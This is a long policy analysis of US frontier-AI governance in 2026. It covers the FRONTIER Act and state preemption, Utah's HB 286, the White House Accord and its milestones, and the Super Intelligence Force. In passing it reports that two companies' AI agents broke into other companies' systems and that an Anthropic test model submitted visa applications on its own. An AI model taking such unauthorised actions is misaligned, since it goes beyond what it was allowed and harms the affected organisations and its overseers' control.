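Congress could strengthen these duties or remove them. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as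 written, it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
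| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a framework, register, and have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

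The spending test would cover young companies that spend heavily but sell little, which California's revenue test puts in its lighter tier. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if no one was hurt. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill also addresses the main weakness of auditing a company against its own framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and for the largest developers the verification organization would judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is generous, since a sufficiently profitable and useful model might pass despite a real chance of disaster. A verification organization could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

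Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in court, but defying one could cost them $10 million a day. This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so officials might no longer be able to improvise with export controls, as they did with Anthropic.

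The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two notable gaps. It lets the department raise the computing and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, as they have done with every earlier level of ability, Congress will have to pass another law to cover those models. The bill also gives employees no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

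Most of the dispute is over Section 9, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still make rules for businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law instead. Under the verification rules, however, a state's case would have to pause during a federal case about the same violations, so an administration unwilling to enforce the law could delay a state by filing its own case and pursuing it slowly.

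On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a revised summary that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would stay in force, and it would override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by 29 November Trahan had not published the full text.

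A federal floor is hard to apply when the state and federal rules are each stricter in different ways. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone is injured, while the federal law allows several days but covers every loss of control. Somebody has to decide which rule protects people more. If the final text leaves that to the courts, companies may face years of uncertainty about which rule to follow.

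### Utah's HB 286

The White House has also tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so these measures depend on judges or on the threat of lost funds.

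In Utah, a letter may have been enough to stop a state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286 in early 2026. The bill covered developers above the same 10^26 threshold, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Large chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill passed a House committee without dissent.

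On 12 February a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force. State bills fail for many reasons, but a Republican legislature had a strong political reason to listen to a Republican White House. The office also asked for no amendment, so Fiefia had nothing to negotiate.

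In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he has since won the seat. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Section 9 of the July text of the FRONTIER Act would block most of it, but Trahan's revision would let any part stricter than the federal law stand.

### One national rule or many

A model is the same product in every state, and its dangers cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need one standard they can follow everywhere. Keith reports that he warns states may define the same AI products differently and that small firms would struggle most with the cost. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts that states lack. OpenAI calls for Congress to adopt the main provisions the three state laws share and then override those laws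 on the same risks.

CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 passed in 2025 alone. The laws on frontier safety are few, resemble one another and apply to perhaps a dozen companies with large legal departments, so the argument that state laws conflict is much stronger for chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes than for catastrophic risk.

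The first argument for state rules is that they already exist. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the federal bill borrows heavily from what they tried first. States can also act when the federal government won't. Carson argues that a federal ceiling would stop them from dealing with harms that nobody has foreseen. Fiefia accepts that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter, so he disagrees with the industry less than it first appears.

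Timing may be the most serious problem. Khan warns that Congress could block state laws before the federal replacement works. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and large developers at least a year to publish frameworks and begin audits. If the bar on state duties took effect immediately, California could lose its working law and have nothing enforceable in its place for a year, or longer if the department were as late as CISA has been with its cyber incident rule. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the first federal audits are complete.

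For frontier safety alone, one good national law would probably be better than several state ones, because it could carry larger penalties and draw on federal expertise. But state laws are useful insurance against a weak federal law or an administration that does not enforce it. A federal floor, which sets minimum requirements and lets states go further, keeps most of that insurance, and the loss of uniformity is modest while the state laws remain so alike.

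### The Congress elected in November 2026

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 in the California Senate and now wants federal safety standards with independent checks, fines and whistleblower protection.

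These majorities can't pass a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that the other side's aim of overriding state laws also takes a compromise between the parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though Republicans controlled the chamber.

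The obvious bargain would give the industry a single set of rules in return for strict audits and reporting. Trahan's floor makes that bargain harder to reach, because companies would get less uniformity for accepting the same duties. Without Obernolte, she may also lose the Republicans who made the July bill unusual. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators had not agreed on whether to override state laws or on what a final bill should include. Competing proposals include a compulsory "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdiction.

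Nat Purser, whose organization campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful than a year earlier, partly because state activity was putting pressure on Congress. Fiefia, Schruers and Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, disagree about most issues here, but at a panel in early December none of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. States may move first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. A company planning for 2027 should prepare for New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January, and for more state bills, and should keep its framework specific enough to satisfy a federal auditor later.

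## Judging whether a framework will last: the White House Accord

A company planning for 2027 also has to decide how seriously to take the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord has almost no record yet, so a forecast of whether it will last has to depend on its design and on who supports it. Eight questions, drawn from how earlier frameworks lasted or lapsed, can guide that forecast.

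### Eight questions

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | A legislature, by a public vote | One official or company, but only by an open decision or on a known date | Nobody has said, so it can fade without a decision |
| Who leads it? | One named person with few other duties and a career deputy | Several leaders, or one with another full-time job | No named person |
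| Who pays? | Money set aside by name for several years | Borrowed staff, or money that one person can redirect | No identifiable money |
| Who checks? | An outsider who can read internal records and publish | An outsider whom the members choose and pay | Only the members themselves |
| What does a breach cost? | A penalty larger than the gain, which someone else imposes | Bad publicity or an uncertain legal risk | Nothing anyone can name |
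| When was it last tested? | Within two years, and most gaps are closed | Long ago, or only in part | Never |
| What happens at the next election? | Staff and duties continue without a new decision | A new leader has to choose to keep it | It ends first |
| Who would fight to keep it? | Influential organizations that use it regularly | Organizations that like it but could manage without it | Only its authors |

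Each answer needs support from a document or a dated event. A plan to hire an auditor is weaker evidence than a signed contract, and a speech is weaker than either. Two people should grade the framework separately and then compare grades. If they disagree, the framework's text is probably vague.

It is better to look for the missing answer most likely to stop the work, and then ask whether anyone is trying to supply it, than to add the grades into a total. The White House pandemic office would have earned a high grade on the first question because only Congress could abolish it, but that did not help once its staff had gone.

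### The text and its signatories

The Accord is one page long. President Trump signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, so the Accord covers fewer of the large developers than those commitments did.

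Each signatory promises four layers of control, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. First, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and keeps the models from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. Fourth, a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

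These layers resemble a public company's checks on its accounts, but accountants have detailed common rules and the Accord has none yet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," so controls intended to catch only crude hacking attempts could pass the audit and still miss a subtle one. The third-party audits of the chemical industry's programme had a similar weakness, since they seem to have checked management systems more than pollution.

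The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which could fill the gap but carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A cautious lawyer might now want the companies to hold fewer meetings and keep shorter minutes, even for talks about testing methods.

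### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Clayton had been in his post for only two months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

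The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. If they attend, members this senior could settle a dispute between departments in an afternoon.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The White House said that the charter establishes the group for 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027. The Force must report to the President and his chief of staff by then. According to Hindustan Times, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

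Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays more details of the charter from the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials said the Force would leave managing risk mainly to the industry. It will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing government powers. The administration can extend the Force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency.

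| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Reporting and response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Study of AI risk by the President's science advisers | Sacks |

Clayton and the White House described this division of work after the first meeting, and it is clearer than the list of leaders suggests (see CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Michael's task, which may matter most, is to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user gets around a model's safeguards). His committee could provide the clear point of contact that federal plans lacked at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings.

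The Force has already had one case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The leaders did not name a deadline for notification or a punishment, and the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

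There appears to be no public budget for the Force. Its members' agencies can lend people and pay for their time, which is reasonable for a four-month study but a poor way to run a reporting line that must be staffed at night for years.

### The Justice Department's task force

Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. They are to organize the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, prevent conflicts between its offices' work, and recommend which offences to pursue first.

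The memorandum mainly targets people who misuse or steal AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. It assigns nobody to enforce the Accord, and the department can't prosecute a company just for breaking a voluntary promise. A case would need an offence, such as deceiving customers or investors.

Two provisions could still affect the Accord. Under the first, the task force will write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures. If the guidance gives credit for a working audit, a company would have a legal reason to keep its auditor after the publicity fades. The second provision is less clearly in the public's favour. If the task force asks, the department's offices should notify it as they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle. National Law Review notes that this is apparently not an approval requirement, but that it tends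 to slow investigations and gives defence lawyers another office to approach.

The task force has no public end date, so it could outlive the Force it is supposed to work with. But its authority comes from a memorandum, and a later attorney general could cancel the task force with another memorandum.

### Five milestones

On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories and set the Accord's first dates. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI, which it owns. The White House published the results, and the wording CNA quotes is firmer for some milestones than for others.

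| Milestone | Date | White House wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" | Commitment |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" | Commitment |
| Announce a roadmap for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" | Commitment |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" | Commitment |
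| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to" | Aim |

A company that tries to meet the last item but fails has broken no promise. This matters because the board committee is the layer with power over the chief executive. The White House also wrote the wording, so a company that missed a date could say it had understood the agreement differently. It would help if each company published the five items in its own words.

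The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should measure. The board committees are to review compliance by 31 January, the same day the standards are due. Newly hired auditors will have had only about a month to work by then, so the committees will probably discuss plans rather than results at their first meetings.

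Some companies could meet several of the milestones without changing much. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees its safety work, and four outside organizations have begun assessing it from within. Whether such arrangements count depends on what the team may inspect and whom it can overrule, and the published milestones don't specify either.

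### The chance that every company meets every milestone

Five milestones for six companies make 30 items. Suppose each company has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each milestone, and the items are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of meeting another. The chance that all 30 are met is then 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. The most likely result is exactly one miss, at 34 per cent. The chance of exactly two misses is 26 per cent, and of three or more, 19 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of no misses, the chance of meeting each item would have to be about 99.3 per cent.

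In practice the items are not independent. All six companies answer to the same White House, and the same headline would embarrass them all. They may also be competing for the same few qualified auditors, so a shortage would delay several of them together. Each company's internal team will probably draft both the roadmap and the minimum standards, so if the team starts late, both will be late. Companies may also copy each other. Once one has published a short roadmap, the rest can follow it closely, and if two miss a date without criticism, a third has less reason to hurry.

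Links of this kind usually make a perfect result more likely, because the misses cluster in fewer places. The table shows extreme cases in which each item is still at 95 per cent.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all 30 are met |
|---|---|---|
| All items are independent | 0.95^30 | 21% |
| Each company meets all five of its items or none | 0.95^6 | 74% |
| For each milestone, either all six companies meet it or none do | 0.95^5 | 77% |
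| All 30 items are met or missed together | 0.95 | 95% |

The expected number of misses is 1.5 in every row. In the last row, there are usually no misses, but there is a one-in-twenty chance of 30. The real case is presumably somewhere between the first row and the last, but nobody has the data to place it exactly.

The result depends even more on the assumed 95 per cent chance of meeting each item, which may be too high. At 85 per cent, the chance of a perfect result is under 1 per cent if the items are independent and 38 per cent if each company meets all its items or none. On average, signatories of the 2023 commitments could show that they had kept about half of their promises. The new milestones are narrower, so companies should do better, though some may again offer no proof.

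Total failure is also unlikely, because forming a team and publishing a roadmap take little effort. Partial compliance is therefore the result to plan for. For example, all six companies might announce a team, five might name an auditor, three might publish standards that an outsider can understand, and two might have board committees that meet in February. A bank that buys from one of these companies should decide beforehand what it would do if its supplier had met three of the five commitments, because otherwise it is likely to accept whatever the supplier has done. It could, for instance, renew the contract for six months instead of two years.

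### Grading the Accord and the Force

| Question | The Accord | The Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it? | Missing. No exit or notice procedure is apparent | Weak. The President can, and it expires on 12 February unless he extends it |
| Who leads it? | Weak. Clayton and Cairncross share the job | Weak. All four leaders have other full-time posts |
| Who pays? | Weak. Each company pays for its own controls | Missing. No budget is apparent |
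| Who checks? | Weak. The companies choose their own auditors | Missing. It reports only to the President and his chief of staff |
| What does a breach cost? | Weak. Bad publicity, and possibly a deception case | Missing. Nothing follows from a late report |
| When was it last tested? | Missing. It is too new | Weak. One incident and no known exercise |
| What happens at the next election? | Weak. The text would stand, but a new President need not care | Missing. It ends well before 2028 unless extended |
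| Who would fight to keep it? | Weak. Signatories that prefer it to a law | Weak. Companies that want one federal contact |

Neither has a strong answer. This is less alarming for the Force than it looks, because its creators designed it as a four-month project. A good report followed by a transfer to a permanent agency would be a success. It would be a problem if the Force expired with its early-warning system half built and nobody appointed to finish it.

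The Accord has no exit procedure, which will probably make it look more durable than it is. People can stop keeping a voluntary promise without cancelling it, so the text could remain on the White House website for years after the last board committee has met. The audits are a better basis for judging the Accord than its continued publication.

The answer about supporters may change soonest. Companies have good reason to defend the Accord while the alternative is a strict federal law. They won't need it if Congress passes such a law, and they will have less reason to honour it if the threat of one disappears. Support is strongest while Congress is threatening to act but hasn't yet acted. That may be the situation in 2027, since no law is likely within the year.

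The next presidential election is a more distant danger. A new president in 2029 could tell officials to end the Force's work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that President Trump did the same with the Biden administration's measures on advanced models. The internal teams and auditors would be safer because they belong to the companies.

### The case for the Accord and the case against

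Supporters can point out that the government moved quickly, going from a signing ceremony to dated milestones in 65 days, while Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act more than four months after its introduction. The four layers also address a real problem, since two signatories had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had joined.

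The administration also thinks cooperation works better than compulsion. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance has spoken of its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Short and Toffel's findings on industrial plants partly support this view, but regulators also oversaw those plants, and the Accord has no regulator.

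Supporters also see the Accord as a possible first draft of a law. It says that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Companies that had run audits for a year could tell Congress what the audits cost and which tests were useless. Having already paid for most of the compliance, they would also have less reason to oppose a law that imposed the same duties on their competitors.

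Critics answer that the Accord is self-policing, a description Trump uses approvingly. He called the agreement "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* explains that it creates no new system of regulation. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would face no penalty. Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

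The critics are right about penalties, and codification is less likely than it sounds. The text sets no date or event that would prompt anyone to propose a law. The Force did not discuss one at its first meeting, and its report must cover the dangers of overregulation. If a law does come, it will probably be on Congress's own initiative.

The critics are less convincing if they mean the Accord is useless. Its dated milestones are easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, and an outside auditor with a contract is hard to dismiss unnoticed. The Accord could still do harm if legislators took it as a reason to delay a law. They could avoid that by treating missed dates as evidence for passing one, and any dates that are met as evidence that companies could afford to comply.

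### How far to trust the procedure

The eight questions come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Anyone who knows that the Civilian Response Corps lost its funding can easily see that it lacked defenders in Congress. The Corps would have been harder to grade in 2008, when it had a new law behind it and plans for more than 4,000 members.

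Failures are also recorded more often than successes. Suppose that 40 out of 100 frameworks fail and 60 last without incident. If investigators and journalists write up 80 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes, the record will contain 32 failures and 12 successes, and the failure rate will appear to be 73 per cent instead of 40.

The same bias can make a harmless feature look dangerous. If half the frameworks in each group had several leaders, the record would contain 16 failures and only six successes with shared leadership. A reader might blame shared leadership for the failures, although it made no difference. Researchers can avoid this bias by following every framework created in a given period, as Lewis did with federal agencies. Nobody seems to have done this for emergency plans.

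There are also too few cases to show which questions matter most. Eight questions with three possible answers each allow 6,561 combinations, and there are only a couple of dozen historical cases. Many of them are American, and several concern the same department. At least one contradicts the procedure, since the infrastructure advisory council lasted nineteen years even though a single official could have ended it.

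For these reasons, the grades are best used to decide what to investigate, not to estimate the probability of survival. The Accord is a fairer test than the older cases because nobody yet knows how it will turn out. Someone who writes down the grades and the reasons for them now can compare them with the facts in two years and see which questions helped.

### What to check on each date

| Date | What is due | What to look for | Worrying sign |
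|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal team, auditor and roadmap | The head of the team, the auditor's name and a roadmap with dates | An announcement that names nobody |
| Early January 2027 | New Congress begins | A bill that turns the four layers into duties | Legislators citing the Accord as a reason to wait |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards and, as an aim, a board committee meeting | Published standards, and the names of the committee's members | Standards that only repeat the Accord |
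| 12 February 2027 | The Force's 120 days end | The report, and an order that extends the Force or moves its work | No report, and no owner for the early-warning system |
| 29 September 2027 | First anniversary | At least one completed audit for each company | An auditor who has left without explanation |

The first date, 1 January, falls during the holidays, so a company that has published nothing by then may only be slow. A company that still has published nothing by the middle of the month is harder to excuse. The auditor's terms are the most useful thing to ask for. They should show whether the auditor can choose which records to see, whether it reports to the board or to the managers it is checking, and whether it can publish a finding that the company dislikes. A company may reasonably keep the price secret, but it has little reason to hide these three terms.

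At the end of January, a reader can compare the six sets of standards. If they differ greatly, the companies have not yet agreed on what their controls should achieve. If they are identical and very general, the companies may have settled on the least that all of them could accept. A reader can also check who chose the members of each board committee. A committee has limited power at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

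The order that extends or transfers the Force in February will probably be a better guide than the Force's report to whether the Accord will last. If the administration moves the early-warning system to an agency staffed around the clock, companies will have somewhere to call. If it extends the Force for another 120 days without funding, the same four officials will do the work alongside their other jobs until 12 June.
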